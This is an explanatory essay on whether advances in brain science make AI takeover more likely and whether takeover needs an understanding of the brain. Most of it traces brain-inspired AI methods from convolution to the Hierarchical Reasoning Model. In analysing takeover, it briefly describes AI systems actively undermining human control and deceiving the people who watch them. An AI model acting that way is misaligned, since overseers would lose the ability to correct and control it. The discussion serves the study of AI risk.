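# Cognitive science, human-like AI, and whether AI takeover requires understanding the human brain first

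## The two claims and the terms they depend on

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back. People debating whether this could happen often refer to the human brain, the only example of general intelligence that has been available to study. Some expect research on minds and brains to make AI more human-like and more capable, and so better able to take control from people. Others think AI cannot take over until either the people who build it or the AI itself understands the human brain far better.

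Each claim can be stated in one sentence but depends on several steps, and a person can accept some of the steps and reject the rest. Much also depends on what "human-like" and "understanding" mean, because people can easily change the meaning of either word in the middle of an argument.

### The sciences and the machines

Cognitive science is the study of how minds perceive, learn, remember, reason and use language. It draws on psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* (1996, last major revision 2023) also includes anthropology and AI. Psychologists mostly run experiments on people, recording, for example, the mistakes they make in deductive reasoning or how fast they work with a mental image. Neuroscientists study the brain directly. They record single neurons through electrodes in animals' brains, scan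 people's brains during mental tasks, and study what people can no longer do after a stroke damages a particular region. So far as anything unites these fields, it is the hypothesis that thinking consists of mental representations, roughly like a computer's data structures, and procedures that work on them, roughly like algorithms.

Most of the AI systems in the current debate are language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. A neural network consists of many simple computing units arranged in layers, with a number on each connection that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. These numbers, called weights, are set through training rather than written by hand.

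Training begins with a stage called pre-training (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The network receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. The training program then computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the fragment that came next. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. A post on Anthropic's *persona selection model* (Anthropic makes the Claude models) compares the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine, and points out that predicting text accurately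 involves generating realistic dialogue between people.

Post-training comes next, and much of it is reinforcement learning, or training by reward. The model writes an answer or takes a series of actions, the result is scored, and the program adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. The score may reflect people's preferences among answers, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of mathematics is correct. An automatic check rewards anything that passes, whether or not a person would have done it that way. Finally, developers can connect the model to tools such as a web browser and a memory, making it an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

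This recipe doesn't require a written theory of how people think. A language model's information about people comes mostly from text that people wrote and scores that people gave. Whether the recipe can lead to human-level AI is a separate and much harder question.

### AGI and takeover

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for an AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but the term is contested. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten equally weighted abilities, including working memory, visual processing and speed. These come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects that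 definition and several others, arguing in part that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a psychological theory to measure AI. The theory identifies what people can do, and so what to test, but it doesn't explain how to build a machine that can do it. Their criteria for AGI also don't closely match the abilities an AI would need to take over. For example, keeping a musical beat counts towards AGI in their framework, but it is hard to see how lacking rhythm would make an AI any less dangerous.

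The nearest term to "takeover" in Bengio and colleagues is "loss of control", meaning scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This can happen actively, when a system undermines human control, or passively, when people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control. "Takeover" names an outcome, so it can cover either route, provided people cannot reverse that outcome.

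### The claim that brain science brings takeover closer

Written out as premises, the claim looks like this:

1. Cognitive science and neuroscience are advancing.
2. Engineers can turn the findings into methods for building AI.
3. AI that uses those methods is more human-like and more capable than it would otherwise have been.
4. More capable AI is better able to take control from people.
5. Therefore, advances in brain science make AI better able to take control from people.

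Few people dispute that the sciences are advancing, but a finding about the mind doesn't immediately give engineers a method they can use, and copying the mind doesn't always improve a machine. Around 1956 the psychologist George Miller summarised many studies that put the limit of human short-term memory at around seven items. An engineer could build that limit into a machine, which would make it more human-like but quite possibly worse at its job. Premise 3 therefore makes two separate predictions, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

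Premise 3 also depends on a comparison with what the same engineers would have built by the same date without the borrowed idea. If more data and bigger computers would have taken them just as far, brain science made no difference to the risk, even if the finished system uses a lot of it. And if AI is itself a branch of cognitive science, as it is according to the encyclopedia, then "cognitive science improves AI" is trivially true whenever AI research improves AI. The claim is only interesting when the findings come from the study of people or other animals and engineers deliberately borrow them. Researchers call the result brain-inspired AI, or NeuroAI. Its most extreme form is what Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, calls brain-like AGI, whose learning algorithms would resemble the brain's in their main features.

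Premise 4 is about ability, not likelihood. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them in ways that lead to loss of control, and people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. More capability helps to meet only the first condition. The fear that brain science will make AI want control requires a further premise about motives, which people tend to assume without argument when they describe AI as "more human-like".

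### Behaviour, mechanism and motives

An AI can resemble people in its behaviour, in its internal mechanism or in its motives, and none of these guarantees the others.

Behaviour is what an observer can see, such as the system's sentences, choices and mistakes. Chatbots are the obvious example of human-like behaviour, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory of why. It proposes that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, so that a user is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the tendency to see AI as human, discusses a similar proposal from Shanahan and colleagues, who describe the dialogue of language models as role-play. They aim to describe the human-like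 performance without crediting the model with human properties that it lacks.

Mechanism is how the system works inside. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) points out that a system might reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human internal representations. It traces the underlying debate back at least to Block, who argued in 1981 that human-like output is possible without any genuine cognitive processing. For example, a machine that looked up each reply in a gigantic list of stored conversations would talk like a person, but nothing in it would work like a brain. Conversely, if engineers copied the wiring of the visual cortex into a device that checks welds for cracks, the device would work like part of a brain without behaving like a person.

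People still infer similar mechanisms from similar behaviour. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests a reason: language is one of the main ways people make their thinking visible to others, so observers may treat similar language as evidence of similar cognition. The paper's main concern is the reverse inference, in which people come to believe their own minds work like language models.

A system's motives are the outcomes its choices consistently steer towards. Applied to machines, the word need not imply feelings. Developers might reward a trading program only for ranking above rival programs, and the program might then give up profit whenever doing so hurts a rival more. That rivalry is a recognisably human motive, even though the program holds no conversations and has no brain-like parts. By contrast, a chatbot that writes a moving plea for its own survival is behaving like a human, but the plea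 alone does not establish whether anything in the system steers towards survival, since a novelist can write the same plea for a character.

Two related ideas, consciousness and human-level performance, cause confusion. Neither claim about takeover requires AI to be conscious. Bengio and colleagues define the capabilities they list as relevant to loss of control purely by observable outputs and their effects, with no assumption about whether the system experiences anything. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* separates human-level performance from human-likeness. A pocket calculator, for example, is far above the human level at arithmetic but is not human-like in any useful sense. A system's ability to take control from people depends on its level of performance. Resemblance to humans in behaviour or mechanism matters if it raises that level or changes what the system steers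 towards.

### The claim that takeover must wait for an understanding of the brain

The opposing argument is shorter:

1. To take over, an AI would need a certain capacity.
2. That capacity depends on an understanding of human cognition.
3. That understanding is far off.
4. Therefore, takeover is out of reach for now.

As it stands this is a template with blanks in it. It does not specify the capacity, or whose understanding is in question.

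If it is the builders who must understand the brain, the capacity in question is usually general intelligence. The claim is then that nobody can engineer a human-level mind without a scientific account of the human one. How far off that account is depends on the state of brain research. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves's "complexity brake", the idea that the brain gets harder to understand the more researchers learn about it, is a reason to expect a long wait.

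If it is instead the AI that must have the understanding, the capacity is something like skill in dealing with people, which includes anticipating what they will do, deceiving those who watch the system, and winning over those who could help it. Bengio and colleagues' list includes theory of mind, which they define as the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning. Researchers can measure how far AI systems are from this capacity by testing the systems themselves, without waiting for neuroscience.

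An invented example shows that an AI's understanding of people is independent of its builders' understanding of people. A company sells software for haggling over used cars. Its engineers have never studied psychology, but they train a network on the records of ten million sales, and it learns to predict, better than any salesman, the price at which a given customer will walk away. This AI understands people in the working sense, though its builders do not. A laboratory, meanwhile, has a complete theory of the human brain, and its scientists use the brain's learning rules to build a machine that proves theorems. They understand people, but their machine has never received any information about human beings and could not predict that an insulted customer might leave.

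The haggling network has a working ability to predict people, whereas the laboratory has a scientific theory of the mind. Theories in cognitive science have a fairly definite form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a target and a pattern of explanation. The target might be why people draw the inferences they do. One pattern is that people have mental representations similar to sentences in formal logic, and that they produce the inferences by applying procedures of deduction and induction to those sentences. Rival theories replace the sentences with mental images, or with populations of neurons and their firing patterns. All of these theories name parts and explain how the parts produce the behaviour.

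Being able to predict people doesn't require such an account. Parents, poker players and con artists can do it, mostly without being able to explain how, and a neuroscientist who can follow a signal through the visual cortex may be hopeless at it. A theory and an ability to predict probably also fail in different situations. Someone with a correct theory can work out what should happen under conditions nobody has observed, such as damage to a particular brain region, but a predictor that relies on past cases may go wrong when a situation doesn't resemble them, as the haggling network might in a country where nobody haggles.

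Confusing two kinds of understanding can make an invalid argument look valid. The argument is valid only if "understanding" has the same meaning in premises 2 and 3. Someone might defend premise 2 by saying that an AI cannot outmanoeuvre people it does not understand, and premise 3 by saying that neuroscience is nowhere near a theory of the brain. Both claims could be true and the conclusion would still not follow, because the first concerns an AI's ability to predict people and the second concerns a theory that scientists do not yet have.

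In a looser version, takeover requires at least one of the two kinds of understanding, no matter which. This makes premise 2 easier to accept but premise 3 harder, because either kind would remove the barrier, so both would have to be far off.

A person can consistently believe both that brain science brings AI takeover closer and that takeover can't happen without it. If builders need a theory of the brain, progress towards one removes an obstacle to takeover, and brain research is the field to watch. But brain science could also help without being necessary. Findings about the brain might let engineers build AI capable of takeover sooner, even if they could have built it without those findings. In that case, brain science would add to the danger, and its slow progress would offer no protection.

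## How findings about brains and minds have entered AI

In 1943 two neuroscientists, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, proposed that a brain cell works like a logic device, either on or off, and that a network of such cells can carry out simple calculations. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they were trying to explain the nervous system and accidentally laid the foundation for artificial intelligence. Today's neural networks descend from their model. But this early influence is weak support for the claim that brain science brings takeover closer, because that claim needs findings to keep reaching engineers in a form they can use.

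A finding has to get through four stages before it makes AI more capable:

1. Researchers observe something in animals or people.
2. Someone abstracts a computation from the observation and leaves the biology behind.
3. Someone turns the computation into an algorithm that does a useful job.
4. The algorithm stays useful as computing power and data grow, even though rival methods improve as well.

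Dates help to show whether a brain finding contributed to an AI method. A finding can't have contributed to a method that came before it, and engineers sometimes add a reference to the brain once their method already works.

### From the visual cortex to image recognition

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported how single cells in a cat's visual cortex responded to patterns of light. Some cells, which they later named simple cells, responded only to light in one place. Typically, light in a narrow central strip excited the cell and light on either side inhibited it, so the cell responded best to a bar at a particular position and angle. By 1962 they had also described complex cells, which responded best to a bar at a particular angle but kept responding when its position shifted. They suggested that each complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that respond to the same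 bar in slightly different places.

The underlying computation looks for a small pattern everywhere, then discards some of the information about exactly where it was. For example, a detector with the weights −1, 2, −1 imitates the excited centre and inhibited flanks. Sliding it along a row of seven pixels, 0 0 0 1 0 0 0, gives 0, −1, 2, −1, 0. If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, so does the 2. A second unit that reports only the largest output gives 2 in both cases, so it detects the spot despite the shift.

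In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built the neocognitron, a network with alternating layers of "S-cells" and "C-cells" that he modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used a similar layout for a network that read handwritten postal codes. They trained it by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Engineers call a network with this layout a convolutional network.

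Here the biology clearly came first, and the engineers used it. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) also counts convolutional networks among neuroscience's contributions to AI. But major success came only in 2012, 53 years after the first report on the cat, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They used a large convolutional network, 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics processors. The right label was missing from their network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

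Eight years later, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested a network with much less of this structure. Their vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and has to learn how the patches relate. It did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but matched or beat them after pre-training on 300 million. The cat-inspired structure helped a great deal when data was scarce, but much of that advantage disappeared with more data.

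### Conditioning, dopamine and temporal-difference learning

Ivan Pavlov showed that a dog learns to salivate at a signal that reliably comes before food. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin showed that pairing two events isn't enough for learning. He taught rats to expect a shock after a noise, then added a light to the noise. The rats learned very little about the light, apparently because the shock no longer surprised them. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into an equation in which an animal's expectation changes in proportion to the gap between what it expected and what it got.

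Their equation updates the expectation once per trial. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who modelled conditioning experiments before they became known for reinforcement learning, wanted a rule that learns from moment to moment. Sutton published its general form in 1988 as temporal-difference learning. The program keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much future reward to expect from its present situation, s. After each step it computes an error:

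error = r + γV(s') − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program has just received and s' is the new situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then moves V(s) by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the learning rate.

Suppose a program learning a board game assigns its position a value of 0.4. It makes a move, receives no reward, and reaches a position with an estimated value of 1. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.4 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the earlier position rises from 0.4 to 0.45. If this happens again, the error is 0.45 and the value rises to 0.495. With more repetitions, it approaches 0.9. The program improves its earlier estimate by using the later one, without waiting for the game to end.

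In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that a signal in the brain resembles this error. Schultz had recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys learning to expect fruit juice after a cue. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is set to 1 for simplicity, the errors given by the rule correspond to the neurons' responses as follows.

| Event | Error from the rule | What the dopamine neurons did |
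|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives before the monkey has learned to expect it | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Fired in a burst |
| After learning, the cue appears unexpectedly | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Fired in a burst at the cue |
| Expected juice arrives | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | Barely changed |
| Expected juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Fell below their normal rate |

This is probably the most famous meeting of the two fields. The algorithm was already nine years old when neuroscientists found something like it in the brain, although people often tell the story as one of AI learning from the brain. Psychology contributed to the algorithm through experiments on animal behaviour. Sutton also acknowledged as a forerunner a draughts program that Arthur Samuel at IBM described in 1959, which adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of later ones. AI came first again in 2020, when Will Dabney and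 colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard reported signs in mice that dopamine neurons encode a range of possible rewards instead of a single average. AI researchers had introduced that idea into their own algorithms a few years earlier.

Temporal-difference learning scaled well as computers got faster. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s used it to learn from over a million games against itself, and played nearly as well as the best humans. The method has also been used to train language models. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions using an algorithm that normally relies on temporal-difference errors to judge whether an output turned out better than expected. In 2024, however, researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced a method that drops the learned value estimate needed to compute these errors. Instead, the model writes several answers to one question,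 and the program compares each answer's score with the group's average.

### Memory replay

When a rat explores, some cells in its hippocampus, a region involved in memory, fire only when the rat is in particular places. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported in 1994 that cells that fired together while a rat moved around tended to fire together again during sleep afterwards. A natural interpretation is that the brain replays the day's experience and learns from it a second time.

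AI has a technique that sounds almost identical, called experience replay. A program stores its past experiences, draws some of them at random, and trains on them again. Replay was central to the system that Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015, which learned 49 Atari video games from the pictures on the screen. They called it a biologically inspired mechanism. When they removed it, the system's score on Breakout fell from 316.8 to 10.2.

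But Long-Ji Lin had published experience replay in 1992, two years before Wilson and McNaughton's report. Related evidence from sleeping rats existed by 1989, but Lin justified replay by arguing that experiences are hard for a robot to obtain by trial and error, so using each one only once is wasteful. Mnih and colleagues also had a statistical reason for using replay. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and a network that trains on them in order tends to learn badly. Drawing old frames at random breaks up the sequence.

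The ablation therefore shows that replay mattered to the system, but not where the idea of replay came from. Replay also wasn't the only solution. In 2016 Mnih and colleagues built another system that didn't need a replay memory. It ran many copies of the program in parallel on multiple processors, each copy at a different point in the game, which also broke up the sequence.

### What "attention" borrowed

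Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of network that relies on a mechanism called attention, named after the mental faculty. Attention lets the model draw on other words in the text as it processes each word. It scores every candidate word for relevance, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the information attached to the words. If two words score 2 and 0, the usual conversion gives them weights of about 0.88 and 0.12.

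Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced this kind of attention to machine translation in 2014 to fix an engineering problem. Earlier networks compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they translated long sentences poorly. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later made public, Bahdanau recalled that he had been thinking of his translation exercises at school, where his eyes went back and forth between two texts. By his account, Bengio supplied the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper. The idea therefore drew on one person's memory of translating, not on a finding in cognitive science.

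Attention in a transformer bears a fairly loose resemblance to human attention. Psychologists have studied attention since the 1950s largely as a problem of limited capacity, such as why a listener can follow only one of two voices. A transformer has no comparable bottleneck and can weigh thousands of words at once. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues built the first transformer in 2017 by relying on attention and removing the part that read text one word at a time. This let processors work on all the words of a training text simultaneously, which explains the transformer's success more convincingly than any likeness to human concentration.

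Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that grew out of a university course, describe transformer attention and pre-training as innovations that mirror processes in the brain. The resemblance may be real, but it would not show that either innovation was copied from the brain.

### Inspiration against computing power

In 2017, Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, published *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* with Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick. The paper gives two reasons for engineers to study the brain. Doing so can suggest new algorithms, and it can support existing ones. If neuroscientists discover that the brain uses a method engineers already have, that method is more likely to belong in a generally intelligent system, so it is worth more effort.

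The second reason explains the dopamine story better than the usual account. Temporal-difference learning came before the 1997 finding, so it couldn't have originated there, but the finding could have encouraged people to persist with it. How much that encouragement mattered is very hard to establish, since Tesauro's backgammon results were already a good reason to persist.

Sutton argued almost the opposite in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay. He wrote that over seventy years of AI, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while and satisfied the researchers, but then progress stalled, and general methods that used growing computing power overtook theirs. Chess programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat those that relied on human chess knowledge, and statistical speech recognition beat systems that encoded what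 linguists knew about words and the vocal tract. He expected search and learning to keep improving.

Sutton, who built his career on an idea from animal psychology, objected to programming in the contents of minds, meaning what people know and how they believe they think. He was not rejecting brain science as a whole. Temporal-difference learning contains no such knowledge because it is a general way of acquiring it, and his argument leaves room for learning rules discovered in animals. Convolution is a harder case because it builds in the assumption that a pattern in an image means the same thing wherever it appears. The assumption is correct, which is presumably why it lasted so long, but the vision transformer shows that with enough data a network can largely do without it.

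*The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, an essay in the neuroscience publication The Transmitter, argues that AI on digital computers advances with the hardware, whereas neuroscience moves slowly. Computers can also perform mathematical operations that biological networks can't easily perform. If the essay is right, then by the time a finding about the brain has spent decades becoming an algorithm, engineers will often have solved the same problem another way.

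Murray goes further in *The promise of NeuroAI*, claiming that engineers mostly solve the hard problems and neuroscientists draw on the solutions afterwards. Replay and the work on ranges of reward support his claim, but convolution doesn't. Bavaresco (2026), in *Are Recent Generative AI Models ‘Thinking’ Thanks to ‘Brain-Inspired’ Design Choices?*, stresses that any working model needs a lot of debugging and adjustment. Even in a clear case of borrowing, it is therefore often unclear whether the idea from the brain or some detail of the implementation made the difference. She also points out that the record is biased because researchers publish the borrowings that succeed. Convolution, temporal-difference learning and replay are famous because they worked, so they can't be used to estimate how often borrowing from the brain succeeds.

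### Measuring the exchange

To avoid relying on famous examples, Renato Duarte, a researcher at the University of Coimbra, analysed citations between neuroscience and AI for The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that the connection is real and growing but narrow. Neuroscience mostly takes tools from AI, and much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. He thinks the actual mechanisms of recent AI owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

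If he is right, this matters more for the takeover claim than any single success does, because the claim is about *advances* in brain science and classical concepts are old. An engineer who uses an idea from 1959 or 1972 would have had it even if neuroscience had stopped decades ago.

Two commentaries in The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* collection see more influence from neuroscience in the evidence. In one, the neuroscientist Kimberly Stachenfeld treats the rising absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers as a sign of substantial influence, and notes that many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain. The number is relevant because a field's influence can grow even while its share of a fast-expanding literature stays small. The parallels are weaker evidence, for the same reason as with attention. The other commentary argues that citations may underestimate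 neuroscience's influence, and that one could instead trace the people who carried ideas between the fields.

Psychologists can bring methods to AI without bringing findings about the mind. David Rumelhart, who popularised backpropagation with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986, was a psychologist. Hinton's first degree was in experimental psychology, and much of the early audience for neural networks also came from that field. But backpropagation is an application of calculus, and neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain could run it in anything like its standard form.

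Citations can also mislead in the other direction. Fukushima cited Hubel and Wiesel because he had built on their work, while Mnih and colleagues cited research on the hippocampus for a technique that Lin had justified on other grounds. A citation count gives both links the same weight. It probably overstates the influence of brain research where authors cite biology they didn't rely on, and understates it where an idea has become so familiar that nobody cites its source.

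AI's influence on neuroscience is easier to find, although it is more limited than the publicity might suggest. Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, examined 855,691 neuroscience papers from 1970 to 2020 and found AI terms in the titles or abstracts of 26,374, about 3%. AI methods also tended to stay within the subfield that developed them. Some neuroscientists now want to go much further. The Transmitter asked nine experts about applying Sutton's lesson to neuroscience by training large models on vast amounts of brain data.

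David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist, has worked in both neuroscience and AI. He spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs, with an appointment at Stanford, and was one of 27 co-authors on the paper by Zador and colleagues that called for investment in brain research to speed up AI. In October 2026 he discussed how the two fields are diverging in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* The article suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, and that neuroscience may still have insights to offer AI in the long term.

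That order is a problem for the view that brain science will bring takeover closer soon. Engineers were still building brain-inspired systems in 2025 and 2026, but if the large benefits are far off, they may come too late to affect whether the present kind of AI becomes dangerous. However, those benefits could arrive sooner than the history of convolution suggests, because neuroscientists are starting to have AI that can analyse brain recordings at scale, which they lacked during the 53 years between the cat experiments and the image-recognition contest.

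## What brain-inspired methods add to AI capability today

In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation brought together about seventy researchers and programme managers to discuss neuroscience and AI. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) drew on the discussion to argue for brain-inspired AI in *NeuroAI and Beyond*. They describe three gaps in current systems: they handle the physical world poorly, they learn in a way that leaves them brittle, and they use energy and data inefficiently. The researchers doubt that scaling alone will close these gaps, and for each one they recommend principles that brains use.

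Most of the proposed systems don't exist yet, so the proposals can't show what brain-inspired methods add to AI now. Published systems can show this if someone has measured how much of their performance comes from the brain-inspired idea rather than from ordinary engineering.

### What advocates say current AI lacks

AI can pass medical licensing exams, but according to Zador and colleagues no robot can crack an egg, separate the yolk from the white and make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen. They blame this partly on how AI is trained. Most large models learn from text, images and video that people collected for them, while animals learn by acting and finding out what happens. A child has usually lifted many things before learning the word "heavy". Zador and colleagues recommend designing a robot's body and its controller together, as evolution did with animals, and training the controller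 to predict the consequences of its own actions.

Zador and colleagues object that AI models usually stop learning once they are released, because developers freeze their weights beforehand. A program that reads medical scans may get worse when a hospital with different scanners adopts it, and it can't correct itself. Developers can give a language model longer inputs or documents to consult, but the researchers regard these as workarounds. They point to a theory in which the hippocampus quickly stores individual events and the neocortex slowly learns general patterns, partly through replay during sleep. Having separate systems lets an animal learn something new without overwriting what it already knows.

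Training one frontier language model takes an estimated 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would need about 285,000 years to use that much. But a company trains a model once and then runs as many copies as it can afford, while every person has to learn from the beginning. The same electricity would run about 14,000 brains from birth to the age of 20, and a popular chatbot has far more users than that. Running the copies takes energy too, so the brain is probably still more efficient, but by less than the first comparison suggests. Efficiency also affects capability when computing power is the limit, because a developer who halves the cost of training can train a bigger model for the same money.

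Yann LeCun, who developed the network that read postal codes, has made a related argument for years. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that AI needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a particular action. A system with a good world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world to train such a model, and that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as the movement of individual leaves. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract summary of what comes next.

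There is some evidence for this approach. In 2025 LeCun and colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, followed by less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It then planned movements that let robot arms pick up and move objects in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. This is useful progress on physical interaction, although these tasks are much simpler than making an omelette. The work also draws fairly loosely on brain science. LeCun is impressed by how quickly infants learn that unsupported objects fall, but engineers who take that ability as a goal still have to find a method for achieving it.

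Many AI researchers share his doubts about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a report it published in March 2025, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and they answered before the models of late 2025 and 2026 came out. The result also supports brain science less than it might seem to, because a person can believe that something is missing from current AI without believing that neuroscientists will find it. The missing piece might be a better way of generating training problems, for example.

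### The words a child hears

Advocates of brain-inspired AI often compare how much language children and machines need. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. That is roughly 12 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many as the child encounters.

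Children also see, hear and touch things, so words are only part of their data. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the optic nerves in about 16,000 waking hours, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. This probably exaggerates how much the child can learn from, because one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't be the whole reason children need trillions fewer words than a language model.

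Evolution also complicates the comparison between brains and artificial networks. Zador and colleagues point out that a genome specifies brain areas and their general connections before any experience, while engineers usually start a network with random weights. The resulting abilities differ too. Llama 3 can write computer code and answer questions about tax law in several languages, tasks that few 13-year-olds attempt.

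Even so, a child's ability to learn a language from so few words shows that much more efficient learning is possible. It is less clear whether imitating children is the way to achieve it. In the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, entrants trained models on at most 100 million words. The organisers reported that the best entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words, at least on the contest's own tests of grammar and understanding. Those entries used an improved version of an existing transformer. Many other entrants tried what seems a much more childlike approach, giving the model simple text before harder text, but most of them gained little or nothing.

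### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore company, announced what looked like a striking success for brain-inspired AI. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a network with only 27 million weights that outscored much larger language models on puzzles. Posts about it on X drew over four million views.

The main test was ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

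The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, has a high-level module and a low-level module. Each has a state, a set of numbers that serves as working memory. If x is the puzzle, z<sub>H</sub> and z<sub>L</sub> are the two states, and f<sub>H</sub> and f<sub>L</sub> are the networks that update them, one cycle goes as follows:

1. z<sub>L</sub> ← f<sub>L</sub>(z<sub>L</sub>, z<sub>H</sub>, x), repeated several times
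2. z<sub>H</sub> ← f<sub>H</sub>(z<sub>H</sub>, z<sub>L</sub>), once

The low-level module works on the puzzle while the high-level state stays fixed. The high-level module then uses the result to update its state, which gives the low-level module a new context. In the published experiments, a single pass had two cycles, each with two low-level updates followed by one high-level update.

An outer loop repeats this process for up to 16 passes, feeding the states from each pass into the next, and a learned signal estimates whether to stop. During training, the program compares its answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights after every pass.

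The researchers based the two speeds on the cortex, where higher areas combine information over longer periods and lower areas handle immediate detail. They also cited slow brain rhythms of 4 to 8 cycles a second and fast ones of 30 to 100, although they noted that their modules don't correspond to particular rhythms. The modules consist of conventional transformer layers, so the brain's influence is in how the system is arranged.

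Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 21.2% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. HRM also found the shortest path through 74.5% of a set of large mazes, on which the language models scored zero. It solved 55% of extremely difficult Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples. The near-perfect Sudoku accuracy that helped make the paper famous came from a version trained on about 3.8 million examples.

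Wang and colleagues also compared their network, HRM, with the mouse cortex. Neuroscientists measure how varied a region's activity is with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. The ratio is 3 if activity varies equally in three directions and 1 if it varies in only one. Before training, HRM's high-level and low-level modules both had ratios close to 41. After training, the high-level module's ratio was about 90 and the low-level module's about 30, a difference of a factor of about 3. The comparable factor for higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. Wang and colleagues called this a striking parallel, but they acknowledged that the correlation didn't show that the hierarchy was necessary for the network's performance.

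### Replacing the brain-inspired part

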